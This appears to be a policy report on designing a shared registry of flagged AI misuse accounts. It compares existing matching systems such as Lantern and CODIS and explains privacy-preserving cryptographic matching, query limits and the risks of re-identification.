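Uploads to Lantern more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of accounts acted on fell by about 69%, even though more companies reported their results. One possible reason is that members uploaded far fewer account details, which made up less than 1% of signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition wants members to upload more of these details and to share newer cases, because some signals concern activity that other companies have already dealt with. The fall in accounts acted on doesn't prove that Lantern became less effective, because reporting is voluntary and, as the Tech Coalition warns, changes from year to year partly reflect how companies process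 signals and record the results.

Lantern's closest test of account matching was a pilot between two unnamed platforms. The first had noticed people repeatedly opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling others to contact them under particular usernames. It passed those usernames to the second platform, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. This rate is high, but the offenders had advertised the usernames themselves. An AI developer that suspected someone of writing propaganda would seldom have such good evidence about their accounts on other platforms.

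#### BSR's human rights assessment

Before launching Lantern, the Tech Coalition hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights, to assess the programme. According to the Tech Coalition, BSR concluded that Lantern had a legitimate aim but could conflict with rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. The assessment also considered discrimination. BSR thought careful management could prevent or reduce the harm. The Tech Coalition used BSR's recommendations to set its rules on checking signals, transparency, government requests and annual reviews.

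BSR later reviewed the expansion into finance. The Tech Coalition describes access to financial services as a right that other rights depend on, including the right to property. A wrong decision by a payment company can therefore do more harm than losing a social media account would. BSR recommended vetting new members carefully, including checking whether they were willing and able to assess appeals and government requests.

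In 2024 three members told the Tech Coalition that they had received government requests for information related to Lantern. The coalition's policy is to reject such requests whenever possible and otherwise disclose as little as the law allows. An AI registry would attract similar requests, and keeping names out of the index would limit what its operator could hand over.

OpenAI is now one of Lantern's 35 participants, so at least one large AI developer already belongs to a system through which companies share account details. But Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, and there would be much more disagreement about what counts as misuse in a registry that covered fraud or political propaganda.

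### How the four systems compare

The systems differ most in when a person becomes identifiable to another member:

| System | What members share or compare | Who learns of a match first | Who releases the name | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prüm II, for DNA | Profiles and reference numbers | The country that searches | The country that holds the name | An official evaluation due three years after operations begin |
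| Ma3tch | Pseudonymised filters | Probably the agency that receives the filter | The agency that holds the file | Official reports on how countries use FIU.net |
| Matchmaker Exchange | Suspected genes and symptoms | The clinicians involved | Usually nobody | Papers on newly recognised conditions |
| Lantern | Account details, links, image fingerprints and keywords | The company that investigates the signal | The company that uploads it, before any match | Yearly counts of signals and actions |

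Software can compare records almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from people. Ma3tch reports matches in real time, but staff still have to check them. In 2025 only five Lantern members connected their own software to Lantern, while 22 relied on its website. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists returned within days of Anthropic's ban, so an AI registry that took six weeks to confirm a match would have been too slow. A 48-hour deadline might have been fast enough if it included the time the companies took to check the match.

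A deadline is easier to impose on governments than on companies. In 2025 only 15 of Lantern's 31 members uploaded signals, although all had agreed to the programme's rules. Some may have had nothing to share. But if most members of a registry searched and few contributed, they would find few matches. This is a reason to consider the EPRIS rule, which lets countries search each other's indexes only if they open their own.

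The nameless systems expose fewer people to other members, but they miss cases that Lantern can catch, because a company can use a Lantern signal to investigate someone it has never suspected. An AI registry that compared only flags would give up that advantage to protect people whom a single developer had flagged, perhaps wrongly.

It is hard to say how many people would need that protection. Lantern's results count the accounts that companies acted on, not those that reviewers cleared. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames the platforms shared in the pilot, or why the second platform took no action on 26.5% of them. Some of those accounts may have been inactive or had too little evidence against them, and others may have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.

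## What would an AI misuse registry store, and where would a match go?

The registry design that follows is hypothetical. It adapts the CODIS rules and borrows from other systems where CODIS has nothing suitable.

### What a record would contain

Each record in the index would have five fields:

| Field | Example | Nearest equivalent in CODIS |
|---|---|---|
| Match key | A scrambled phone number | The DNA profile |
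| Contributor code | Developer A | The laboratory's identifier |
| Record number | 50211 | The specimen number |
| Misuse category | Fraud | The part of the index that holds the profile, such as offenders or crime scenes |
| Expiry date | One year after upload | None |

The user's name, the conversations and the reasons for the flag would stay with the contributor.

The category has to be coarse, because a specific one like "fake support for Kenya's energy minister" comes close to naming the user. "Influence operation" is enough for another developer to send a match to the right team. The software would ignore the category when searching, because the same person may use one company's model to write scam scripts and another's to write phishing emails.

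CODIS profiles have no expiry date because a person's DNA does not change. But a phone company may reassign an abandoned phone number to a new customer, so an AI misuse registry should delete each record after a fixed time unless the contributor renews it.

A developer often has several identifiers for one account, such as an email address and a phone number. It could upload each as a separate record, so that only the developer would know they belonged together. Separate records could still produce useful matches, because one email address can be enough to link two accounts. CODIS has to keep its 20 loci in one profile, because thousands of people may share the same numbers at any single locus.

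The FBI's conditions for uploading crime-scene DNA would also suit a misuse registry fairly well. A developer would have to document that an employee had reviewed the misuse, that the identifier appeared to belong to the person responsible, and that staff had checked whether it belonged to someone innocent. Without the last check, a fraudster who paid with a stolen card could get the cardholder added to the index.

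### Which identifiers could serve as match keys

A good match key stays with a person for years, is hard to change and gives little away if it leaks. None of the identifiers that AI developers hold does all of this:

| Match key | How long it lasts | How someone could avoid a match | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Often years | Open another one for free | Often a name, and accounts on other services |
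| Phone number | Until the owner gives it up | Rent a number for a few cents | The country, and the subscriber through the phone company |
| Payment card | Until it expires | Use another card or buy through a reseller | The cardholder, through the bank |
| Device | Until the owner replaces or resets it | Use another device or disguise its settings | Links between accounts, including those of other people in a household |
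| Verified identity document | Often years | Use someone else's document or a forgery | Name, date of birth and face |
| Hash of a file or prompt | As long as people reuse the item | Alter the file or reword the prompt | That the account handled that item |
| Numerical summary of behaviour | As long as the habits last | Change habits or vary the prompts | What the person works on, and how |

Many online services ask for a phone number to discourage fake accounts, but verification costs the people who make them very little. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a text-message verification in the year to July 2025 at $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts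 at once. Verifying 20,000 accounts would cost about $5,200 at the average American price and almost $99,000 at the Japanese one.

Rented numbers could also link strangers. The Cambridge researchers found that vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. If one customer rented a number to open an account at developer A and another rented the same number to open one at developer B, the two would look like the same person.

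Payment details can reveal links between accounts that use different email addresses. Anthropic used shared payment methods, among other signs, to connect accounts in a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a reseller's card could link people who have nothing to do with each other. Many users of free services have no card on file.

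A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and identical files produce identical hashes. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, AI developers can already get hashes of known abuse material from institutions such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Because abusers circulate the same files, developers can use these hashes to find and report copies on their own systems.

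Prompts vary much more. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking request for data analysis that arrives tens of thousands of times, in slightly different versions, from hundreds of accounts. Changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so *BinaryShield* is designed to preserve some of a prompt's meaning. Even an exact match may show only that two people copied a prompt from the same website.

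Behaviour is harder to disguise than an email address, and Anthropic has built what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems to spot distillation. To compare fingerprints, two developers would have to produce them with the same software and agree how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A fingerprint detailed enough to pick out one user might also let an outsider work out who that user was. It would be safer to leave behaviour out of the index and let the developers compare it after another key had matched.

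### Why the best keys depend on identity checks

A passport is much harder to replace than a phone number. Some of OpenAI's products and features require customers to verify their identity with a government document and, if asked, a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation. To enforce that limit, OpenAI needs a way to recognise a person who tries twice, so it presumably already uses identity as a match key internally.

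Matching across companies would be harder. Someone could show a passport to developer A and a driving licence to developer B, and the document numbers would differ. Both documents give a name and date of birth, but some strangers share both. A numerical template of the person's face could link the two documents, but the registry would then hold biometric data.

Most accounts would have no such key. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes requests for identification as occasional, and Anthropic is introducing checks for a few uses. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, in June, an Anthropic spokesperson said a new policy on identity documents applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The checks were meant to let them appeal.

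Appeals are a poor source of match keys. A user who thinks the flag was a mistake has good reason to submit a passport to appeal it, while a fraudster can abandon the account and open another. The registry could therefore end up with the strongest keys for the people most likely to be innocent.

A registry might also break Anthropic's promises about identity data. *Identity verification on Claude* commits the company to keeping that data between the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. Developers would have to decide whether uploading a scrambled passport number counts as sharing it.

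One of those partners, Persona, stores the documents and selfies of Anthropic's users. Gioino (2026) reported in February that Persona also provides age checks for OpenAI. In principle, Persona might notice when the same person had verified with both developers. But it says that it only processes the data and that its customers control it, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Both developers would therefore have to agree to the comparison.

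Relying on one vendor would also make any security failure there more serious. In February researchers found nearly 2,500 Persona files that anyone could open online. The files showed that Persona's software could check faces against watchlists. Persona replied that the files came from an isolated testing environment and that no personal data had leaked.

#### Checking scientists before they get access

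Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose much stricter identity checks for users of AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They base the proposal on the rules that require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

Under the proposal, a scientist would apply for access through a university, hospital, company or other research institution. The institution would confirm the scientist's identity and vouch for the project. The company hosting the tool would then look for designs that resembled known pathogens and for activity that did not fit the stated purpose. For example, an influenza vaccine researcher could generate sequences resembling viral proteins, but someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would face closer review for doing the same. The company could not suspend anyone until a person had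 reviewed the case.

The closest published proposal to a registry of flagged AI users seems to be a shared list that covers only biological tools. A company that withdrew a person's or institution's access because of misuse would add them to the list, which other companies could see. Unlike CODIS, the list would show those companies who was on it before they had a match.

The list could work because an institution would tie each account to a real person. A banned scientist can get a new email address in minutes, but would need another institution to vouch for them.

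A general chatbot would be difficult to run this way. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of people have legitimate uses for general-purpose models, but see little reason for someone without an institution to use the most dangerous biological tools. They also accept that a government could set up a fake institution and that nobody can check who uses a model that people run on their own machines.

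*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes stricter checks for more dangerous tools. Anyone could download the least risky biological tools, while users of riskier ones would have to show they were legitimate. If developers adopted this approach more widely, a registry would have strong match keys for the few people who use dangerous tools and weaker ones for everyone else.

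### From a flag to a hit

Suppose that developer A finds someone using its model to write sales scripts for a fake investment firm. The user signed up as "Mark Evans", a name that A has never checked. The case might go as follows:

1. A reviewer at A reads the conversations, confirms the fraud and closes the account. A keeps the evidence and uploads two records, one for the email address and one for the phone number.
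2. Ten weeks later, developer B flags "Laura Stone" for building websites for bogus stockbrokers. B uploads its own two records while its investigation continues. The email addresses differ, but the phone numbers agree.
3. The software sends both developers a match number, the two record numbers, the misuse categories and a contact at the other company. The FBI asks laboratories to include similar details when they write to each other about a match between two crime scenes.
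4. Each developer checks that the phone number belonged to the account in its files and that its flag still stands. They then exchange a fixed set of facts, such as the dates of activity, the type of scam and any web addresses involved.
5. The developers decide whether the accounts are connected and record the outcome.

If both accounts were promoting the same fake firm, A and B would confirm the match. If B then used A's web addresses to find four more accounts, the match would count as a hit because it helped an investigation. B would still decide under its own rules which accounts to close.

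If the only connection was a rented phone number, A and B would close the match without confirming it. Neither should treat the other's flag as support for its own. If they recorded different outcomes, someone would have to settle the disagreement, as state CODIS administrators do for laboratories.

Even a confirmed match would leave both companies without a real name, like a CODIS match between two unsolved crimes. With a CODIS offender match, the laboratory can check who the person is, but company A has only a name the user typed into a form.

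A developer can sometimes work out who is behind an account. Anthropic traced one distillation campaign to the Chinese company Moonshot by matching technical data sent with the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. A file like that resembles a solved crime but is weaker than an offender record, because no court has convicted anyone. Subject to the law, a registry could let each developer decide whether to disclose such a name, as the FBI lets each jurisdiction do for solved cases.

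The registry could also adopt the FBI's rule that a match counts as a hit only if it helps an investigation. Developers often close an account when they flag it, so many matches would connect two accounts that were already closed. Such a match would count only if it helped identify something new, such as more accounts or the organisation behind them.

FBI rules also generally count one fewer hit than the number of matching samples. Suppose the Bangladeshi propagandist's 29 accounts had been spread across several developers and all shared a phone number. Under these rules, the registry would count at most 28 hits, although the accounts form 406 possible pairs. Counting every pair would exaggerate the registry's success, because all the matches would involve the same person.

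### Who should hear about a match?

In the example, both developers receive the match at the same time. The registry could instead notify only the developer that uploaded first, or send the match to a neutral reviewer:

| Who receives the match | What the other developer learns | Who can act on it | What happens if the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Each learns that the other has a flag | Either developer | If one ignores the match, the other can follow it up |
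| A, which uploaded first | B learns nothing until A makes contact | Only A at first | B never finds out |
| A neutral reviewer | Neither developer learns anything until the reviewer makes contact | Only the reviewer at first | Neither developer finds out |

CODIS notifies both laboratories of a match, and the FBI makes each responsible for contacting the other. If a registry did the same and A ignored the match, B would still know whom to ask.

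As with Ma3tch's filters, a developer could abuse this design to seek information about its rivals' customers. B could upload a large business's email address as a false flag and wait for a match. Audits and written reasons for each flag would make this riskier for B.

Notifying only A would prevent B from getting an immediate answer and give A time to withdraw a mistaken flag before B learned of it. But B could still upload an address in advance and wait for A to flag it, because B would then be the earlier contributor. A also has less reason to hurry, since it may have closed its account weeks ago, while B's investigation is still open. The registry could notify B if A did not respond within 48 hours, but the scam might continue during that time.

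A neutral reviewer could dismiss poor matches before either company heard about them. Callisto, a nonprofit that helps survivors of sexual assault find out whether someone else has named the same perpetrator, offers a precedent. A survivor enters an identifier for the perpetrator, which Callisto says may be a social media handle, email address or phone number. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a design in which a lawyer can read an entry only after another user has named the same person. Rajan explained in a talk that the lawyer speaks to the two users separately and can then put them in touch.

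In the 2018 design, users also enter details of the incident for the lawyer to read. A reviewer at an AI registry would see only two match keys and a few other fields. To judge the match, the reviewer would have to ask A and B for evidence, and they would learn from the request that there was a match. The developers could upload encrypted summaries of their cases for the reviewer to open, but then the registry would hold much more sensitive information.

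For most matches, notifying both developers is better, because they have the evidence and each can press the other to respond. A reviewer might be worth the trouble for suspected work on biological weapons, where a false link could ruin a scientist's career. These matches would probably be few enough for a small team to handle, but the team would have to work fast.

### Searching flagged accounts or every customer

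B learned about A's flag only because it had already come to suspect Laura Stone on its own. It could have caught her sooner by checking every new customer against the registry, but that would also have meant searching for huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected. Even if cryptography hid their details from the operator, more searches would produce more false matches.

The bigger change would be that a single flag has more power. When the registry checks every customer, one developer's mistaken flag can count against a person at every other developer.

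Feldman and colleagues favour a shared list partly because they worry that a company will hesitate to ban a customer who can immediately go to a competitor. But they leave the details of appeals to each company. A scientist whom one company wrongly listed might lose access to tools across the field, with no guarantee that the other companies would reconsider the evidence.

CODIS does not search the general public. Rapid DNA checks at police booking stations come closest to an all-customer search, but they cover only people the police have already arrested.

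A compromise would be to search the registry only when someone applied to use an especially dangerous tool. These applicants would be relatively few, and they would already have proved their identity, so the match keys would be stronger. A match could lead to a review instead of an automatic refusal. Limiting searches this way would do nothing about someone like Laura Stone, who needs only an ordinary chatbot to build her websites.

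## Can flagged identifiers be matched without being revealed?

In the example of Mark Evans and Laura Stone, developers A and B each upload a scrambled phone number. The scrambling has to turn the same number into the same code at both companies, or the software couldn't find a match. But anyone who can repeat the scrambling can also use it to test guesses, and phone numbers are easy to guess.

### Why hashing is not enough

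The simplest way to scramble an identifier is to hash it. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker can hash every possible phone number and see which result matches. There are about ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

Ordinary hardware comes close to that speed. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues listed about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide and ran through all of them in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 506 million possible American mobile numbers take less than a second. They also built a 30.4-gigabyte lookup table, small enough to fit on a phone, that recovers more than 99.99% of numbers in under 50 milliseconds each.

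Email addresses are harder to list in full, but a rival developer can hash its own customers' addresses and check which ones match the index. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies not to treat hashed identifiers as anonymous. They cited BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

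Websites protect stored passwords by adding a different random string to each one before hashing it, so an attacker has to crack each one separately. A registry cannot do this, because A and B would then get different codes for the same phone number.

The index could use a deliberately slow hash instead of a fast one. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google service whose hash takes about 0.7 seconds on a desktop processor. At that speed, one computer would need about 220 years to try ten billion numbers, but a thousand computers would need only 81 days. Checking whether one person was in the index would still take 0.7 seconds.

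Hashes of pictures have a similar weakness. Companies look for copies of abusive images with perceptual hashes, which change little when somebody crops or compresses a picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes an attack that uses a hash to approximate the original image. All the commonly used perceptual hashes were vulnerable, so they need almost as much protection as the pictures. Fingerprints of prompts or behaviour also have to preserve some of the original's meaning, so developers should test whether they can be reversed in the same way before sharing them.

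### Applying a key to a number the server cannot read

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. But A and B both need to produce codes, and if both hold the key, staff at either company can still run through all ten billion numbers. The developers could give the key to a separate server, but then they would have to send that server their users' phone numbers.

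An oblivious pseudorandom function solves this problem by letting a server apply its secret key to an input it cannot read. The developer gets the finished code but learns nothing about the key, and the server learns neither the phone number nor the code, according to *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, a 2023 specification by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues.

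The usual method comes from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a technique from the 1970s that lets two people agree on a secret over an open line. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy, but working out which power somebody used is extremely hard. For a phone number x, it goes like this:

1. Developer A uses a public rule to turn x into a starting number, M(x).
2. A picks a random number r, keeps it secret and sends the server M(x)ʳ.
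3. The server raises this to the power of its key, k, and returns M(x)ʳᵏ.
4. A removes r, which leaves M(x)ᵏ. This is the code that A uploads to the index.

The method works because the powers can be applied in either order: (M(x)ʳ)ᵏ = (M(x)ᵏ)ʳ. A can therefore apply r before the server applies its key k, and remove r afterwards.

In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, suppose M(x) is 3 and the server's key is 5. A picks r = 2 and sends 3², which is 9. The server computes 9⁵, or 59,049, and returns the remainder, 8. To undo its r, A raises 8 to the power 6 and gets 13. This works because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps and 2 × 6 is one more than 11, so the power 6 undoes the power 2. A would have got the same result by using the key directly, since 3⁵ is 243, which also leaves 13.

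Developer B then flags an account with the same phone number. B picks r = 7 and sends 2, the remainder of 3⁷. The server returns 9, and B removes its own r and also gets 13. The index now holds two records with the code 13, so the software reports a match.

The server saw a 9 from A and a 2 from B, and nothing connects the two. A different phone number could have produced the 9 with a different r, so not even unlimited computing power would reveal which number A sent. The key has weaker protection. Anyone can find the 5 in this example by trial and error, so real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long.

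The index operator sees the codes but has no key to test guesses with. A separate operator runs the key server and holds the key, but never sees the codes.

Both developers have to write the identifier in exactly the same way. A Kenyan phone number that starts with +254 at one company and 0 at the other would produce two unrelated codes. Google's password service converts usernames to lowercase and drops the part of an email address that names the provider. A registry should keep the provider, because the same name at two providers may belong to two different people.

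### Comparing two lists directly

Two developers could also match identifiers without a central index. With private set intersection, they learn which entries their lists have in common but not what else is on the other's list.

In the Diffie–Hellman version, developers A and B each have a secret key, a and b respectively. A raises M(x) to the power a for every entry x on its list and sends the results to B, which raises them to the power b and returns them in the same order. They then swap roles and repeat the process with B's list. An entry on both lists produces the same number both times, because (M(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (M(x)ᵇ)ᵃ.

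In the toy arithmetic, suppose that A's key is 2, B's key is 5, and each has flagged two phone numbers:

| Entry | Starting number | After its owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first flag | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| A's second flag | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| B's first flag | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| B's second flag | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The 8 appears on both lists, so A and B know that their first flags share a phone number. A also sees a 4 in the last column but needs B's key to work out which phone number it came from.

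This leaves no central store for a thief to copy. However, the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would form 15 pairs, and each pair would have to repeat the comparison as new flags came in. Nobody outside the pair could limit the number of searches or check what they were for.

### Two systems that already do this

Google's service tells people when a username and password they use have appeared in a data breach. It launched as a Chrome extension in February 2019, and nearly 670,000 people installed it in the first month. The extension checked 21 million logins against more than 4 billion stolen credentials and found that 1.5% were unsafe. About a quarter of the warnings led people to change their password.

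The browser and Google's server each apply a secret key, as A and B do above. Sending the whole database to every browser would be impractical, so the browser also reveals the first two bytes of its hash, and the server sends back only the entries that begin with those bytes. With a billion credentials in the database, that comes to about 15,000 entries, or 435 kilobytes per login.

Those two bytes tell Google a little about the user. Thomas and colleagues estimate that at least 357,000 other username and password pairs in the world begin the same way, so each user is hidden among many possible matches. A registry would probably be small enough for a company to download in full, so the company wouldn't have to send even those two bytes. A million entries of the same size would take up 29 megabytes.

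Google's password check hides from the server whether a password was on the list. This works for a service that only needs to warn its own user, but a registry that notifies both developers needs the index operator to see that two codes match.

SecureDNA is closer to what AI developers would need. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The order may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences could help someone evade the check, so the system hides both. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe keeping the key and the scrambled list on separate servers. They tested the system on 67 million base pairs, the units that make up DNA, from real orders in the United States, Europe and China.

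The prototype could screen ten billion base pairs a year for about $8,000. Its key servers handled 4,400 base pairs a second on modest hardware. If a phone number takes no more computation than a base pair, one such server could process a billion phone numbers in under three days. So the cost of the cryptography would do little to stop developers from checking every customer for a match.

### What a query limit can and cannot prevent

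None of these methods stops a developer from testing guesses one at a time. It can enter any phone number, get the code and see whether the index returns a match. Hagen and colleagues make the same point about messaging apps, where private set intersection hides people's address books but cannot stop someone from trying one number after another.

The usual defence is to limit queries. The table shows what someone could do with 10,000 a day:

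| What someone wants to know | Numbers to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 1 million days, or about 2,700 years |
| Every flagged American mobile number | 506 million | About 138 years |
| Which of a company's million customers have a flag | 1 million | 100 days |
| Which of a newspaper's 500 staff have a flag | 500 | Less than a day |
| Whether one known person has a flag | 1 | One query |

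The limit makes it impractical to copy the whole index, but it does almost nothing to protect a person someone already wants to look up. If the limit were cut from 10,000 to 100 a day, checking all million customers would take 27 years, but checking the newspaper's staff would take only five days.

WhatsApp is an example of matching without an effective limit on queries. Its app tells users which of their contacts have an account, so its servers have to check whether phone numbers are registered. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested about 7,000 numbers a second from a single university server, without trying to hide it, and found 3.5 billion accounts. At that speed, testing all ten billion ten-digit numbers would take about 17 days. WhatsApp has since fixed the problem.

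A limit also works only if the server can verify who is sending the queries. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who controlled one of SecureDNA's servers could pose as an honest DNA manufacturer and make queries under that manufacturer's daily limit. SecureDNA corrected this in a later version.

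The right query limit depends on which accounts developers may look up. If they may look up only accounts they have flagged, they need one query per identifier, and an unusual number of queries would stand out. If they check every new customer, a large developer might need hundreds of thousands of queries a day, and a few improper ones would be hard to spot.

### False uploads

Encryption makes it harder to catch a developer that uploads false flags to learn about a rival's customers, because neither the key server nor the index can read the identifiers.

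An auditor could check entries afterwards by choosing some record numbers at random and asking the contributor for the identifier and the case file behind each one. Running the identifier through the key server again would show whether it produced the code in the index. A developer that had uploaded a customer's address without a reason would have to forge a case file.

Random audits, like query limits, are weak against targeted snooping. If the auditor checks 5% of records, a developer with one false upload has a 95% chance of escaping notice, compared with less than 1% for a developer with 100. The rival also learns of the match and will ask to see the evidence, which may deter targeted snooping better than audits do.

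The key server could also cheat, for example by using a different key for one developer so that that developer's flags never matched anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues specify a version in which the server proves with each answer that it used the right key, without revealing the key.

### Splitting the key

The most dangerous form of cheating is collusion between the key holder and whoever runs the index, who together could test unlimited guesses. At the speed of SecureDNA's test servers, one machine could test ten billion phone numbers in about 26 days, and 26 machines could do it in about a day. A hacker who stole the key and a copy of the index could do the same.

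SecureDNA splits the key among several servers so that nobody holds all of it. Baum and colleagues illustrate a design with five servers, any three of which can produce a code together. Stealing two shares reveals nothing about the key, and the system keeps working if two servers go offline.

The method, called Shamir secret sharing, is easiest to see with three servers, any two of which can together recover the key. The key, which was 5 in the toy example, is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line rises by 1 at each step, its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 7 and 8, and each server gets one of these heights as its share. Two points determine a line, so any two servers could work out where it crosses the axis. A single server couldn't, because lines through its one point can cross the axis at any height.

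The servers never need to reassemble the key. With the first two shares, the key is twice the first minus the second, or 12 − 7 = 5. When A sends its 9, the first server raises it to the power 12 and returns the remainder, 9. The second raises it to the power −7 and returns 6. A multiplies the two remainders to get 54, which leaves 8 after division by 23, the same answer the single server gave.

A thief could still steal one share this year and another next year. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes how servers can prevent this by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same key. In the straight-line picture, the servers change the slope but keep the starting point. The codes in the index stay valid, and an old share is useless with a new one, provided the servers delete the old shares.

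Splitting the key helps only if the people who hold the shares are unlikely to collude. If the AI developers ran the servers themselves, a large enough group of them could read the others' flags.

### Letting users prove they are not on the list

In anonymous blocklisting, the user's own device proves, without giving a name, that the user is not on the list, so the developer does not look the user up.

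In a basic design, a trusted organisation checks each person once and puts a secret number on their device. Whenever the person opens an account, the device produces a ticket from that secret. Nobody can work out the secret from a ticket or tell that two tickets came from the same device. If a developer catches the person committing fraud, it adds that account's ticket to a shared list. The next time the person signs up anywhere, the device has to give a zero-knowledge proof that its secret did not produce any ticket on the list. This kind of proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

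A banned user could not escape the ban by getting a new email address or renting another phone number. But the system fails if the same person can get a second secret, so the trusted organisation has to recognise people who come back for another. That requires an identity check that most AI users never go through. A reseller could also buy access from people with clean records.

The proofs also take time. In the basic design, the device must process every ticket on the list. If each took a millisecond, a list of 100,000 would add 100 seconds to every sign-up. More elaborate designs reduce this work.

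Tokens are quicker. Davidson and colleagues mention Privacy Pass, a system built on an oblivious function, in which a user passes a check once and receives tokens to use later. The website that accepts a token cannot connect it to the original check. A registry could issue tokens to people who were not on the list, but someone flagged the next day could keep using any unexpired tokens.

Anonymous blocklisting is also a poor substitute for CODIS. The developer learns only that somebody failed the test, so it has no other company to call and no evidence to compare. If the first developer had flagged the wrong person, nobody would notice unless that person complained. Most AI developers already have their customers' email addresses, and often their payment card details, so hiding customers' identities from them achieves little.

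### Quantum computers and old records

Diffie–Hellman methods are not safe against quantum computers, because a large enough one could work out which power somebody had used and so find the key.

A developer's messages to the key server would stay secret even then, because the developer uses a new random r each time, but the index would not. Any contributor knows at least one phone number and the code it produced, which is enough for a quantum computer to calculate the key. With the key, the contributor could then test every phone number against an old copy of the index. Direct comparison between two developers has the same weakness. If A kept a copy of B's list and the two had one flag in common, A could eventually find B's key and read the rest of the list.

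Deleting records after a year protects people only if nobody has kept a copy. Many people keep a phone number for decades, so a list stolen in 2027 could still identify them if someone decoded it years later.

Developers now have more reason to plan for this. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether Diffie–Hellman is among them. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to quantum-resistant methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

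The US government's quantum-resistant standards are not affected, but they cover exchanging keys and signing messages, so a registry could not simply use one in place of an oblivious function. Sharma and Srivastava's design uses a newer branch of mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers while still splitting the key. Its servers have to work one after another, whereas SecureDNA's can all answer at once. The design is a research proposal from August 2026, and cryptographers usually want years of failed attacks before they trust a new method.

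### The match itself

Cryptography can hide the people who do not match, but two developers cannot investigate a match without learning that it exists. In *DP-PSI*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2022) consider it a flaw of ordinary private set intersection that each company learns which of its users the other also has. Their version adds random errors so that neither company can be sure about any one person. This suits two advertisers who only want to know roughly how many customers they share, but it would not help A and B, who need to know which account to investigate.

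The index operator cannot read the phone number, but it can see that A and B have flagged the same one, when they did so and for what kind of misuse. If a third developer uploads the same code, the operator can add that flag to the history.

A and B learn more, because each can see the user's account. If Laura Stone had given B her real name, B would learn from the match that another AI company suspected her of fraud, before anyone at A had agreed to disclose anything.

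## When does a rare profile give a person away?

If the index held descriptions of how people used AI models, anyone who could read them could search for people who matched. The number of matches could range from one to thousands, depending mainly on how rare the behaviour was. Encryption can hide a phone number from anyone without the key, but it doesn't make a description of behaviour less distinctive.

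### How many people fit a profile

Suppose N people could be behind a record, and a share p of them fit its profile. The expected number who fit is N × p. These people are the record's anonymity set, and a larger set hides each person better but makes matching records less reliable. If a profile fits 1,000 people, two records with that profile probably belong to different people, so a profile is useful for matching only if N × p is far below one.

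Forensic laboratories make the same calculation. The State of Maine's *CODIS Entering Uploading and Searching Casework DNA Profiles* (2025) describes match estimation as a way to approximate how many matches a partial or mixed profile would produce in a database of a given size. A profile that barely meets the FBI's one-in-ten-million threshold would match two people by chance in an index of 20 million.

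Maine's analysts can run a trial search before they save a weak profile, and may leave the profile out if it matches 100 or more candidates. If a profile produces numerous matches in the national index, the FBI may ask the laboratory to reclassify it, which deletes it from that index. A privacy rule would do the opposite of these CODIS checks and remove profiles that fit too few people.

Apart from identical twins, almost no two people share a complete DNA profile, so the anonymity set is one person. If one person in ten matched at each of the 20 loci independently, one in 10²⁰ would match at all of them. Among eight billion people, the expected number of chance matches would be less than one ten-billionth.

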